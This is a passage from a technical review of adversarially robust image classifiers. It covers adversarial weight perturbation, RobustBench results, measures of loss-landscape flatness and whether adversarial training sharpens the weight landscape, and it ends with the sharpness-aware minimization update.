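AWP remains in use, mostly as one component of larger methods. *SAFE* (2026) applies it to brain–computer interfaces trained by federated learning, in which several clients train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client perturbs the weights during its local training. *GRAPE* (2026) treats AWP as a standard example of stabilizing adversarial training in weight space and combines the idea with a network that grows during training.

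The most elaborate recent version is for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) freeze CLIP's original weights and train only small low-rank matrices added to them. They restrict the adversarial weight perturbation to the same low-rank form and allow it more freedom in layers where they estimate high curvature. Another loss term keeps the model's internal representations of clean and attacked images close together. After training on ImageNet, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was less than half its value after ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy under attack was 22.4%.

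Chopra and colleagues take this as evidence that sharp minima make models vulnerable. They cite a fine-tuning method with high curvature and 0% accuracy under attack, but that method included no adversarial training, which is a simpler explanation for its failure. An older adversarial method in their comparison had almost the same largest eigenvalue as their own method (1.8 against 1.6), so the evidence that curvature makes models vulnerable is weaker than the contrast with ordinary fine-tuning suggests.

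RobustBench is the usual benchmark for image classifiers trained from scratch. It is a public leaderboard that ranks models by robust accuracy, mainly under AutoAttack. In April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 threat model had 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Its developers used a very large residual network and 300 million synthetic images. The model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), none of the 98 robust models in this category is newer than 2024, so the ranking may not reflect the latest methods.

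On CIFAR-10, the 2020 AWP model trained with additional unlabelled images ranked 33rd, with 60.04%, and the one trained without them ranked 56th, with 56.17%. The best model trained without additional images, real or synthetic, reached 58.09%, only about two points more than AWP had in 2020, and it used a larger network. The models far above that figure were all trained on more data. On CIFAR-100, AWP ranked 30th with 28.86%, against 42.66% for the leader, and one of the entries above it combines AWP with another method.

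## Flatness measured across many training methods (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021)

Wu and colleagues had compared only five networks and judged their flatness by eye. Stutz and colleagues instead used two numerical measures and applied them to networks trained with about twenty methods. One measure correlates strongly with robust loss on test images, which is the best evidence so far for a link between flatness and robust generalization. However, it correlates less strongly with robust error, and a network's confidence affects both its flatness and its robust loss.

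### What the plots missed

Stutz and colleagues began by plotting the robust loss along random directions in weight space, as Wu and colleagues had done. Their baseline, a network with plain adversarial training and no early stopping, had a robust error of 62.8% under AutoAttack. Reducing the batch size from 128 to 8 lowered the error to 58.2%. Switching instead to Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, lowered it to 57.5%. Yet in the plots, the loss landscapes of both networks looked less flat than the baseline's.

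Other methods did fit the expected pattern. Networks trained with AWP (54.3% robust error) and with Entropy-SGD (58.6%), an optimizer that favours wide regions of low loss, looked flatter than the baseline in random directions. But in adversarial directions, found by attacking the weights to raise the loss, the AWP network looked particularly sharp, even though AWP trains against such changes. Plots also don't show how much flatness a network needs.

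### Two measures of flatness

Both measures compare the robust loss before and after a change ν in the weights w. The change must stay within the relative ball introduced earlier, so in each layer its norm is at most ξ times the norm of that layer's weights.

Average-case flatness is the average rise in robust loss over random changes from this ball:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\, w+\nu),\, y\big)\Big] \;-\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\, w),\, y\big)$$

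Worst-case flatness is the rise under the most harmful change:

$$\max_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\, w+\nu),\, y\big)\Big] \;-\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\, w),\, y\big)$$

Stutz and colleagues average both over 1,000 test images. Despite the name, a higher value means a sharper network.

For the average case, Stutz, Hein and Schiele set ξ = 0.5, so a random change can be up to half as long as the layer's weights. They draw ten changes for each batch of 128 images and attack the images afresh each time. For the worst case, they set ξ = 0.00075, which limits the change to less than a thousandth of the length of the layer's weights. They search for the harmful weight change and the harmful image changes together, in 20 steps with ten restarts, whereas AWP finds them one after the other.

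The radii differ so much because moving the weights in a random direction does little harm. At ξ = 0.25, the average-case values of all the networks lay between 0 and about 0.4. Random changes of half a layer's length move the weights far from the minimum, so average-case flatness measures tolerance to heavy noise in the weights more than it measures curvature.

The rescaling test described earlier changed the largest Hessian eigenvalue about fourfold in either direction but barely affected the new measures. Average-case flatness was 1.21 for the original network, 1.27 with doubled weights and 1.36 with halved weights. Worst-case flatness stayed between 6.48 and 6.50. The test covered only convolutional layers followed by batch normalization.

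The eigenvalue was also unreliable for comparing training methods. Entropy-SGD's eigenvalue was 5,773, almost three times the baseline's, although its average-case value was among the lowest in the study. The two measures are not fully comparable, because Stutz and colleagues computed the Hessian on the clean loss.

### The experiment

All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The baseline trained for 150 epochs against a seven-step PGD attack with radius 8/255, and its learning rate fell tenfold at epochs 60, 90 and 120. Stutz and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time. They tried TRADES, MART and AWP, additional unlabelled images, stronger data augmentation, noisy or softened labels, limits on the size of the weights, smoother activation functions, and different optimizers, batch sizes and learning-rate schedules. Unless otherwise noted, the results are for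 the network at the end of training, without early stopping.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele list results for 74 models in *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, with several settings for most methods. They measured robust loss with 20-step PGD, keeping the worst of ten restarts for each image, and robust error with AutoAttack.

Across these models, average-case flatness and robust loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranking of the models, was 0.87. The flatness measure subtracts the original robust loss from the perturbed one, which by itself would lower the correlation, so the way the measure is built does not explain this result. Average-case flatness measured on clean images had a correlation of only 0.27 with robust loss.

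Worst-case flatness had a correlation of 0.54 with robust loss. Stutz and colleagues contrast this with Wu and colleagues' emphasis on adversarial directions. They note that the worst-case measure is more sensitive to the choice of radius, but it is also noisy. When they retrained the baseline, its worst-case value fell from 6.49 to 5.1. Such noise weakens any correlation, so the lower figure of 0.54 is not good evidence that adversarial directions matter less than random ones.

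When only the strength of a single method changed, flatter networks usually still had lower robust error. Without weight decay, average-case flatness was 2.53 and robust error was 65.7%. With the strongest weight decay, they were 0.51 and 58.1%, and the three settings in between followed in order. AWP with a perturbation size of 0.001 was an exception. It lowered robust error to 58.7%, but the network was sharper than the baseline in both the average case (1.44) and the worst case (13.82). Weight clipping, which caps the size of every weight, reversed the average-case pattern. The tightest cap gave the most robust network and the highest average-case value, though the worst-case values followed the usual order.

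Stutz and colleagues also measured flatness during training. The baseline was most robust at epoch 60, just as the learning rate first fell. Afterwards its test robust loss, both flatness measures and the largest Hessian eigenvalue all rose, which means the network became less flat. For every method where early stopping improved robustness, it also gave a flatter network. These measurements confirm what Wu and colleagues had seen in their plots, but they are open to the same objection, that many properties of a network change together once it starts to overfit.

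### Rows that fit and rows that do not

The table lists some of the 74 models, with their training and test error under AutoAttack. Its worst-case flatness values use a radius of 0.003, while the 0.54 correlation uses 0.00075. At the larger radius, the published values give a similar correlation with robust loss, about 0.50.

| Training method | Robust error, test | Robust error, training | Robust loss, test | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
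|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8% | 10.7% | 3.91 | 1.22 | 6.49 |
| Constant learning rate of 0.05 | 62.9% | 37.8% | 1.92 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Label smoothing | 61.2% | 8.0% | 2.12 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| GeLU activation | 61.1% | 3.2% | 4.27 | 1.56 | 4.13 |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 46.1% | 1.59 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Batch size 8 | 58.2% | 31.4% | 2.22 | 1.55 | 12.27 |
| Adam | 57.5% | 52.3% | 1.46 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
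| AWP | 54.3% | 43.1% | 1.31 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Additional unlabelled images | 48.9% | 43.2% | 1.18 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

The two most robust networks support the flatness account. Training with additional unlabelled images gave the lowest robust error of all 74 models, and early stopping could not improve it. AWP was much flatter than the baseline on both measures, although its curve in adversarial directions had looked very sharp. That curve extended to a relative distance of 0.025, about eight times the radius used for the table, so AWP's flatness in adversarial directions seems to depend on how far the weights move. Adam also had a much lower average-case value than the baseline, contrary to how it looked in the plot.

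Entropy-SGD was the flattest method in the study's main table on the average-case measure, but its robustness was middling. It misclassified 46% of the training images under attack, so it had little robustness to carry over to new images. The network trained at a constant learning rate is a clearer exception, because it was nearly as flat as AWP on the average-case measure and flatter on the worst-case measure, but no more robust than the baseline. The network trained with a batch size of 8 was sharper than the baseline on both measures, but its error rate was 4.6 percentage points lower.

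GeLU is a smooth alternative to the ReLU activation. Stutz and colleagues write that GeLU and two similar functions seem to improve flatness without a clear gain in robustness. Their table supports the flatness claim only for the worst-case measure, which fell from 6.49 to 4.13 with GeLU (lower is flatter). The average-case measure rose from 1.22 to 1.56 with GeLU, and also rose with the other two functions.

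Label smoothing trains the network to give some probability to the wrong classes. It nearly halved both average-case flatness and robust loss but lowered robust error by only 1.6 points. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of each robust error rate is about 1.5 points, so this improvement could be due to chance.

### Robust loss and robust error

Robust error counts wrong answers, whereas robust loss also depends on how confident the network was. A network that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. If the loss on an attacked image is higher than that, the correct class has a probability below 0.1, so at least one of the other nine classes has a higher probability and the network misclassifies the image. Reducing the loss on such an image from 6 to 3 makes the network less confident in its mistake but doesn't correct it.

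The average robust loss of the overfitted baseline was 3.91, far worse than random guessing. Most of this loss came from test images that the network misclassified with high confidence, though the loss on correctly classified images also rose during overfitting. Stutz and colleagues found that robust error fell along with robust loss when the average loss was below about 2.3, but changed little with it above that level. In their published results, each additional unit of loss goes with about seven more points of robust error among the 34 models with a robust loss below 2.3, and about one more point among the other 40.

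A comparison of label smoothing and label noise also shows that a method can remove much of the excess robust loss without preventing many misclassifications. Label noise replaces a fraction of the training labels with random ones, so on average it gives the network the same kind of softened target as label smoothing. At a strength of 0.3, smoothing lowered robust loss from 3.91 to 2.12 and robust error to 61.2%, while noise lowered them to 1.62 and 56.2%. Stutz and colleagues suggest that the additional randomness of noisy labels might explain the difference.

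The main correlation of 0.85 is between flatness and robust loss. Stutz and colleagues chose robust loss to avoid the break at 2.3. They write that the relationship is also visible with robust error, but they give no coefficient. The values in their tables give a correlation of about 0.65 between average-case flatness and robust error. Flatness accounts for about 72% of the variation in robust loss but only about 42% of the variation in robust error. The correlation with error is 0.26 among models below the break and 0.38 among those above it. Correlations normally weaken somewhat when the range is narrower, but flatness is still a poor guide to the error rates of models with similar robust losses.

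### The RobustBench check

Stutz and colleagues also measured eight published models from RobustBench. Most were larger networks than a ResNet-18, and all had been stopped early. Their average-case values ranged from 0.08 to 0.70, and their robust losses from 1.02 to 1.98. Stutz and colleagues conclude that these models were both flatter and more robust than their own, in line with the main result. But they compare models stopped early with models trained to the end, and they had already shown that early stopping improves both flatness and robustness.

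Among the eight models themselves, however, the flatter ones tended to have higher robust loss. The correlation between the average-case flatness value and robust loss is about −0.84. The model by Carmon and colleagues had the lowest robust error, 40.8%, but was the least flat, with an average-case value of 0.70. The model by Engstrom and colleagues was much flatter, at 0.23, but had a robust error of 49.2%. Eight models with different architectures and training data are too few to establish an opposite rule, though correlations in a later test of 1,344 models also contradict the flatness account. At the least, the RobustBench models do not show that flatness can rank networks that have all avoided robust overfitting.

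### Confidence as a common cause

Higher confidence can raise a network's robust loss and sharpness without adding any errors. Suppose a two-class network under attack scores the correct class 1 point above the wrong one on one image and 1 point below it on another. Random changes in the weights shift each difference up or down by 2 points with equal probability. Multiplying the final layer's weights by 4 keeps every decision the same, but the differences become 4 and −4, and the shifts become 8.

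| | Original network | Scores multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust error | 50% | 50% |
| Robust loss | 0.81 | 2.02 |
| Average rise in robust loss under weight changes | 0.37 | 1.99 |

The relative ball does not correct for this, because it cancels only changes of scale that leave the network's outputs unchanged, and multiplying the final scores changes the predicted probabilities. Among networks that differed only in confidence, flatness would therefore correlate strongly with robust loss but not at all with robust error.

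One of the RobustBench models, by Pang and colleagues, resembles the low-confidence case. It misclassified only 14.9% of clean test images, but its clean loss was 1.84, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.16 for the correct class. It had by far the lowest average-case value of the eight, 0.08, but also the highest robust loss and a middling robust error of 45.8%. Low confidence can evidently make a network look very flat without making it unusually robust.

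Recent theory also connects sharpness with confidence. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) proves that one quantity based on margins sets an upper limit on both the largest curvature and the calibration error, which is the mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Because the quantity grows exponentially as the margin becomes more negative, a few confident mistakes can dominate it. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a related effect for small changes in a network's internal features. For these changes, the slope of the loss outweighs the curvature, and the slope depends on the error in the predicted probabilities.

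Sharpness and miscalibration need not move together despite the upper limit, and they did not always do so in the experiments of Morosini and colleagues, which used small networks with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. During training, the correlation between sharpness and calibration error on test images averaged 0.98 with sharpness-aware minimization but −0.10 with Muon, a recent optimizer. Confidence could therefore plausibly explain part of the 0.85 correlation, but nobody has shown how large a part. Stutz and colleagues did not report results for networks matched by confidence, although they note that reducing a high robust loss mainly means reducing the confidence of wrong answers.

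### Loose fitting and the question of cause

Flat networks also tended to fit their training data loosely. Across the 74 models, average-case flatness has a correlation of about −0.65 with robust error on training images, as strong as its correlation with robust error on test images. Stutz and colleagues observe that successful methods prevent the network from converging on the training examples. They suggest that strong regularization, meaning any limit on how closely the network can fit, works because it leads to flatter minima. The removal experiments of Yu and colleagues suggest a simpler possibility, that the looser fit prevents robust overfitting and flatness is a by-product.

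Early stopping helps to show what flatness was tracking. Stutz and colleagues divided the methods in their main table into three groups by final robust error:

| Final robustness | Average-case flatness | Robust error at end of training | Robust error with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.40 | 54.3% | 53.6% |
| Average | 0.69 | 58.7% | 56.0% |
| Poor | 1.21 | 61.0% | 54.4% |

At the end of training, the sharpest group was the least robust. With early stopping, it was more robust than the middle group and within a point of the best group. Sharpness at the end of training thus reflected how much robustness a method had lost through overfitting, but it poorly predicted the best robustness the method could reach.

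*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that regularization in ordinary training often increased sharpness while improving performance on new data. Data augmentation, alone or combined with sharpness-aware minimization, raised test accuracy by more than 15% and increased two of the sharpness measures about a hundredfold. These experiments did not use the robust loss, so they do not directly contradict Stutz and colleagues, but they show that a regularizer can improve generalization without flattening the landscape. It is therefore risky to credit flatness whenever flatness and generalization improve together.

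As a predictor of robustness, the average-case measure works best for recognizing overfitted networks. Its practical value is limited, because the strongest correlation comes from measuring flatness on labelled test images under attack, and anyone with those images can measure robust loss and robust error directly. Stutz and colleagues found that flatness measured on training images also predicts test robust loss, but less clearly.

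The best evidence that flatness helps cause lower robust error comes from methods designed to flatten the landscape. Entropy-SGD, weight clipping and AWP all lowered robust error relative to the baseline. But in the settings shown in the main table, all three also left robust training error at 39% or more, compared with 10.7% for the baseline, so the improvement could come from flatness or from a looser fit to the training images. A causal test would need networks with the same confidence and the same fit to the training images, but different flatness.

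## Does adversarial training itself sharpen the weight landscape?

Wu et al. and Stutz et al. compared robust networks with one another. Most comparisons with ordinary networks suggest that robust ones have sharper landscapes when training uses cross-entropy, but a recent study found the opposite with squared loss. A 2021 theorem addresses the question for logistic regression, but its main condition can't hold for realistic data. Most of these studies measure each network on the loss it minimizes, so they compare the clean loss around an ordinary network with the robust loss around a robust one.

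### Early measurements

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019) found, to their surprise, that adversarial training sharpened the landscape instead of flattening it. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 until it converged, generated one adversarial example for each training image, and fine-tuned the network for 200 epochs on the original and altered images together. They repeated this for three attacks: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), PGD, and stAdv, which moves pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. In filter-normalized plots, the original network had the smoothest landscape. The FGSM network had the sharpest, followed by the PGD network and then the stAdv network.

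These networks were not very robust, however. The FGSM network correctly classified 75.2% of test images under FGSM but just 12.1% under PGD, even with a radius of only 1/255. The adversarial examples also stayed the same throughout fine-tuning, so the network could learn those particular changes. Plots based on fixed examples also have the flaw that Wu and colleagues later corrected. Prabhu and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a trained network may lead to sharper minima than training from scratch.

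An earlier study, *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018), reported the opposite. The robust models produced by five kinds of adversarial training were at points with smaller curvature than the original model.

### Sharpness and attack strength

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, provided better evidence by generating fresh attacks throughout training and varying their radius. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with radii from 0 to 8/255 and small networks on MNIST's handwritten digits with radii up to 0.4. The twenty largest Hessian eigenvalues rose consistently with the radius. To rule out a difference in the overall scale of the loss, they divided the eigenvalues by the average loss at random weights. On CIFAR-10 this average ranged only from 2.303 to 2.307, so the correction had little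 effect. The correction also doesn't answer the rescaling objection, which concerns the size of the weights.

Their explanation is that a small change in the weights can abruptly change the worst perturbation of an image. They prove the bound

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

where L_ε is the robust loss, and the constants L_θθ and L_θx limit how fast the weight gradient changes with the weights and with the image. The last term doesn't shrink as the two sets of weights approach each other, so the gradient can jump. For example, a model with one weight θ, input 1 and loss log(1 + exp(θ)) has the robust loss log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)). With ε = 0.6, its slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at θ = 0, where the attacker switches from lowering the input to raising it.

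The trained networks behaved similarly. When Liu and colleagues moved the weights in a random direction, the attacks stayed nearly the same and robust error did not change, but along the direction of greatest curvature, the attacks changed considerably and robust error rose sharply. Liu and colleagues treat this as an obstacle to optimization and recommend increasing the attack radius gradually during training, which lowered a ResNet-18's robust error under ten-step PGD from 55.0% to 53.5%.

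Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, tracked the eigenvalues over 200 epochs of ordinary training, adversarial training and AWP, all on the same type of ResNet-18. In adversarial training, the largest eigenvalues stayed small until the first learning-rate cut, rose about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150, and kept rising after the second cut. AWP limited this rise. In ordinary training, the largest eigenvalues also rose after the first cut but fell almost to zero after the second.

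Part of the reason is that a high learning rate keeps training out of sharp regions. Near a minimum, gradient descent with momentum κ and learning rate η is stable only if the largest eigenvalue is below 2(1 + κ)/η. With κ = 0.9, this limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. Each cut in the learning rate therefore allows a sharper minimum but does not force training into one. The ordinary network had the same limits and still ended up in a flat minimum.

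The ordinary network probably became so flat because it fitted its training images almost perfectly. The curvature of cross-entropy approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and a robust network never gets that close to 1 on attacked images. Some of the measured difference in sharpness may therefore come from how closely each network fits its training data.

### Paths between ordinary and robust networks

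Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, studied the landscape between networks instead of the landscape around each one. They joined pairs of networks with weights w₁ and w₂ by a curve

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2 w_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

and trained the middle point θ to keep the average clean loss along the curve low. For VGG networks on CIFAR-10, this worked for two ordinary networks, for two robust ones and for one of each. The robust loss, however, rose to a hill between the ends in every case. When they trained the curve on the robust loss instead, the hill disappeared for pairs of the same kind but remained between an ordinary network and a robust one.

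Liu and colleagues also trained curves on the robust loss to connect two robust networks, but their curves were no longer flat at larger attack radii. The results may differ because the studies used different architectures and curves.

A hill in the loss between two networks doesn't show how steeply the loss rises immediately around either of them. Zhao and colleagues did find that robust loss along the curve correlated strongly with the largest Hessian eigenvalue, but they took the Hessian with respect to the image rather than the weights. Their results show that ordinary and robust networks occupy separate regions of the robust-loss landscape, but not which region is sharper.

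### The curvature that an adversary adds

Logistic regression is simple enough to calculate the effect of an adversary exactly. The model has a weight vector w, each label y is 1 or −1, and the loss on an input x is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). If the attacker can add any perturbation δ with Euclidean length at most ε, the most harmful choice points directly against the correct answer, δ = −yεu, where u = w/‖w‖. It lowers the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖, so the robust loss is

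$$\ell_\varepsilon(w) = \log\big(1+\exp(-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|)\big)$$

Let x′ = x − yεu be the attacked input and p the probability that the model gives to the wrong class on it. Differentiating once gives the gradient −p y x′, and differentiating again gives the Hessian

$$\nabla^2\ell_\varepsilon(w) = p(1-p)\,x'x'^{\top} \;+\; p\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|w\|}\,\big(I-uu^{\top}\big)$$

The first term is the usual curvature of logistic regression, evaluated at the attacked input. The second term arises because the worst perturbation changes direction when w does. It adds curvature pε/‖w‖ in every direction orthogonal to w and none along w.

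For example, take w = (1, 0), x = (2, 0) and y = 1:

| Attack radius ε | Probability p of the wrong class | Curvature along w | Curvature orthogonal to w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.420 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.336 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.197 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0 | 1.000 |

The total curvature increases with the radius, but the largest eigenvalue first falls from 0.420 to 0.269 and then rises to 1. An attack can reduce the sharpness in the steepest direction because it shortens the input. A model with 784 weights, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, would have 783 orthogonal directions. At ε = 0.5, its average curvature in a random direction would be about 0.09, compared with 0.0005 without an attack. Plots along random directions are therefore particularly likely to show sharpening.

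Liu and colleagues also state a theorem that, for logistic regression on separable data, a larger radius increases the curvature in every direction. The theorem does not hold for the actual robust loss, because they set ‖w‖ = 1 before differentiating, which turns ε‖w‖ into a constant. This removes the orthogonal term and leaves the original input x in place of x′. In the example with ε = 0.5, their formula gives a curvature of 0.597 along w. The correct value is 0.336, which is lower than the curvature without an attack.

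### The sharpening theorem

Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, keep the dependence on ‖w‖ and derive the full Hessian. They assume that training has reached weights w* at which the gradient is zero for each data point separately. The first term of the Hessian then vanishes, and the curvature in directions orthogonal to w* becomes ε/(2‖w*‖). They conclude that a stronger attack produces a sharper landscape.

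The condition is far too strong. The gradient on each point is −p y x′, so with finite weights it vanishes only if x′ = 0. The perturbation must therefore be exactly as long as the input and cancel it, so that the model gives each class a probability of one half, as in the last row of the table. Because u is the same for every data point, all the inputs must also be identical, apart from a change of sign between the classes. The condition also cannot hold at two attack strengths on the same data, although the theorem compares models trained at two strengths. In the MNIST experiments that accompany the theorem, the Euclidean radius was at most 1, which is too small to cancel a typical digit, whose length is about 9.

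The formula for the Hessian is still correct without the condition. At any given weights, an attacker who responds to changes in w adds curvature that a fixed set of perturbed images would not. This does not show that a trained robust model is sharper than a trained ordinary one, because training also changes p and ‖w‖.

On some data, the difference disappears in the long run. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) study data that a linear model can separate even after every permitted perturbation. They prove that under adversarial training the weights then grow without limit, while the robust loss goes to zero. Their proof is for ℓ∞ attacks, but they note that most of their results extend to other norms. As the weights grow, p goes to zero and both terms of the Hessian vanish, as they do without an attack. Xu and Zhang's proposition that a sufficiently low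 robust loss requires large Hessian eigenvalues therefore can't hold in full generality.

The robust model may still be sharper at any point before that limit. For example, after 1,000 training steps from zero weights on the single input (2, 0), with a learning rate of 1, the curvature along w multiplied by ‖w‖² is about 0.017 without an attack and 0.048 with ε = 1. The attack reduces the margin the model can achieve, so the loss and its curvature fall more slowly.

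Multiplying by ‖w‖² gives the curvature for a change of fixed relative size, as in filter-normalized plots. In these units, the orthogonal term is pε‖w‖ instead of pε/‖w‖, so for a given p, shorter weights make the model flatter instead of sharper. Filter normalization rescales only the plotted direction, so it doesn't give the models weights of about the same length, contrary to what Yamada and colleagues argue. However, they did check that the length of the weights changed little with the radius in their eigenvalue measurements.

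### Random noise

Yamada and colleagues also analysed training with random noise to find out whether any noise in the images would have the same effect. If each pixel receives independent noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, the average of the matrix in the first term of the Hessian is xxᵀ + (ε²/3)I. The second term is absent because random noise doesn't depend on the weights. At their largest main radius, 16/255, the added ε²/3 is only 0.0013, and the factor p(1 − p) reduces it further.

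In their theorem for random noise, the curvature goes to zero as the loss reaches its minimum. Comparing this with the theorem for adversarial noise exaggerates the difference, because the first assumes that p goes to zero and the second assumes that p is one half. The comparison also uses random and adversarial noise of the same size, even though they are not equally harmful. In 784 dimensions, a random perturbation is nearly orthogonal to w and typically changes the score by only 1/28 as much as an adversarial one of the same length.

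In the experiments, adversarial noise sharpened the landscape much more than random noise. Training with random noise of Euclidean length up to 1 left test accuracy at 99.95% in every run, while adversarial training with the same limit lowered it to 99.62%.

### The MNIST and ResNet-18 experiments

Yamada and colleagues tested logistic regression on only the zeros and ones of MNIST. The filter-normalized loss curves became steeper as the attack radius increased, and the three largest Hessian eigenvalues grew almost linearly with the radius. These results fit the orthogonal term, although the theorem's condition did not hold.

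The same experiments provide little evidence of a link with poor generalization. The models usually did slightly better on test images than on training images, partly because training stopped when test performance was best. At the largest ℓ∞ radius, 76.5/255, robust accuracy was 95.40% on the training set and 96.64% on the test set. Yamada and colleagues emphasize that the absolute difference between training and test accuracy grew with the radius, but a difference in favor of the test set is not overfitting.

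They then trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and again the curves became sharper with the radius. The table gives accuracy under PGD, with clean accuracy in the first row:

| Attack radius | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | Gap | SVHN, training | SVHN, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.00% | 93.89% | 5.11 | 100.00% | 96.13% | 3.87 |
| 4/255 | 81.90% | 69.73% | 12.17 | 83.53% | 73.51% | 10.01 |
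| 8/255 | 63.81% | 50.98% | 12.83 | 70.96% | 51.82% | 19.14 |
| 12/255 | 50.83% | 36.69% | 14.14 | 64.58% | 36.93% | 27.65 |
| 16/255 | 47.56% | 25.61% | 21.95 | 60.93% | 29.59% | 31.34 |

Here the gap does widen as the landscape sharpens, though unevenly. On CIFAR-10, it grew by only two points between 4/255 and 12/255.

### The opposite result with squared loss

Feng and Paudice trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with squared loss, computing each update from all the training data. In ordinary training, the largest eigenvalue usually rose to about 2/η, the limit of stability without momentum, and stayed near it. In adversarial training, it first rose, then oscillated and fell well below that level. Small random perturbations of the images did not have this effect, so changing the images at every step was not enough to cause it.

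They reproduce the contrast in a model with two weights, a and b, whose output for an input z is b(a + z). The only training example has input 0 and target 0. Without an attack, the loss is zero whenever ab = 0, and gradient descent can settle at a sharp point with a = 0 and b far from zero. An attacker who can change z can make the loss positive whenever b is non-zero, so training must drive b to zero. For a small learning rate η, the final sharpness is then of order η + c², where c is the attack radius, instead of close to 2/η.

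The choice of loss probably explains much of the disagreement with Xu and Zhang. Squared loss keeps its curvature even when a network fits the data perfectly, so Feng and Paudice's ordinary networks did not become flat at the end of training. Feng and Paudice also hold the adversarial examples fixed when computing the Hessian, which ignores how the attacker would respond to changes in the weights and may understate the sharpness of the robust networks. Xu and Zhang make the same simplification, but it would understate the sharpening they found.

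### Why both findings can be true

Adversarial training can sharpen the weight landscape and still flatten the input landscape. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes lower input curvature in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 than in an ordinary one. In a particle-physics application, *Enhancing generalization in high energy physics using white-box adversarial attacks* (2024) found no visible correlation between weight sharpness and input sharpness. In logistic regression, the two can move in opposite directions. For a given p, a smaller ‖w‖ reduces the input curvature, p(1 − p)‖w‖², and increases the orthogonal weight curvature, pε/‖w‖.

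Sharpening is also compatible with the finding that flatter robust networks tend to generalize better. The evidence for sharpening comes from comparing networks trained on different tasks, while the other finding comes from comparing networks trained on the same task. An ordinary network can lie in a flat region of the clean loss and have no robustness. For example, the original network of Prabhu and colleagues had the smoothest landscape of the four but classified none of the test images correctly under PGD. Adversarial training can make such a network sharper and far more robust. Among networks trained against the same attack, those that overfit more can still be sharper and less robust than the others.

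Yamada and colleagues also conclude that narrowing the robust generalization gap requires a flatter landscape. Their experiments don't establish this, because a larger perturbation radius makes the task harder and could increase sharpness and the gap independently. In their logistic regression, the landscape sharpened without any overfitting.

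## Sharpness-aware minimization and weight averaging

AWP both trains on adversarial examples and flattens the weight loss landscape, so its success does not show what flattening achieves by itself. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) normally flattens the loss on clean images. It makes networks more robust to very small attacks, but much less so than adversarial training does. Weight averaging does not change the training loss and replaces the final weights with a mean of earlier ones. It often reduces robust overfitting, though there is little evidence that it does so by finding flatter regions.

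### The SAM update

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* introduced SAM as a way to improve accuracy in ordinary training. The method minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

$$\min_{w}\; \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+v)$$

As with PGD, the inner maximum has no exact solution, so SAM approximates it with one step. For each batch of clean images, training proceeds as follows:

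1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current weights w.
2. Move the weights uphill by a distance ρ, using v = ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again on the same images, now at w + v.
4. Return to w and apply the second gradient there.

The second gradient doubles the cost of training. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack costs about eleven times as much as ordinary training.

AWP is the counterpart of SAM for adversarial training, but it limits the weight perturbation to a fraction of each layer's norm, while SAM limits it to an absolute length ρ for all the weights together. The rescaling objection therefore applies to SAM. Adaptive SAM (ASAM) corrects for this by scaling the perturbation to the size of the weights.

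### Robustness to small attacks

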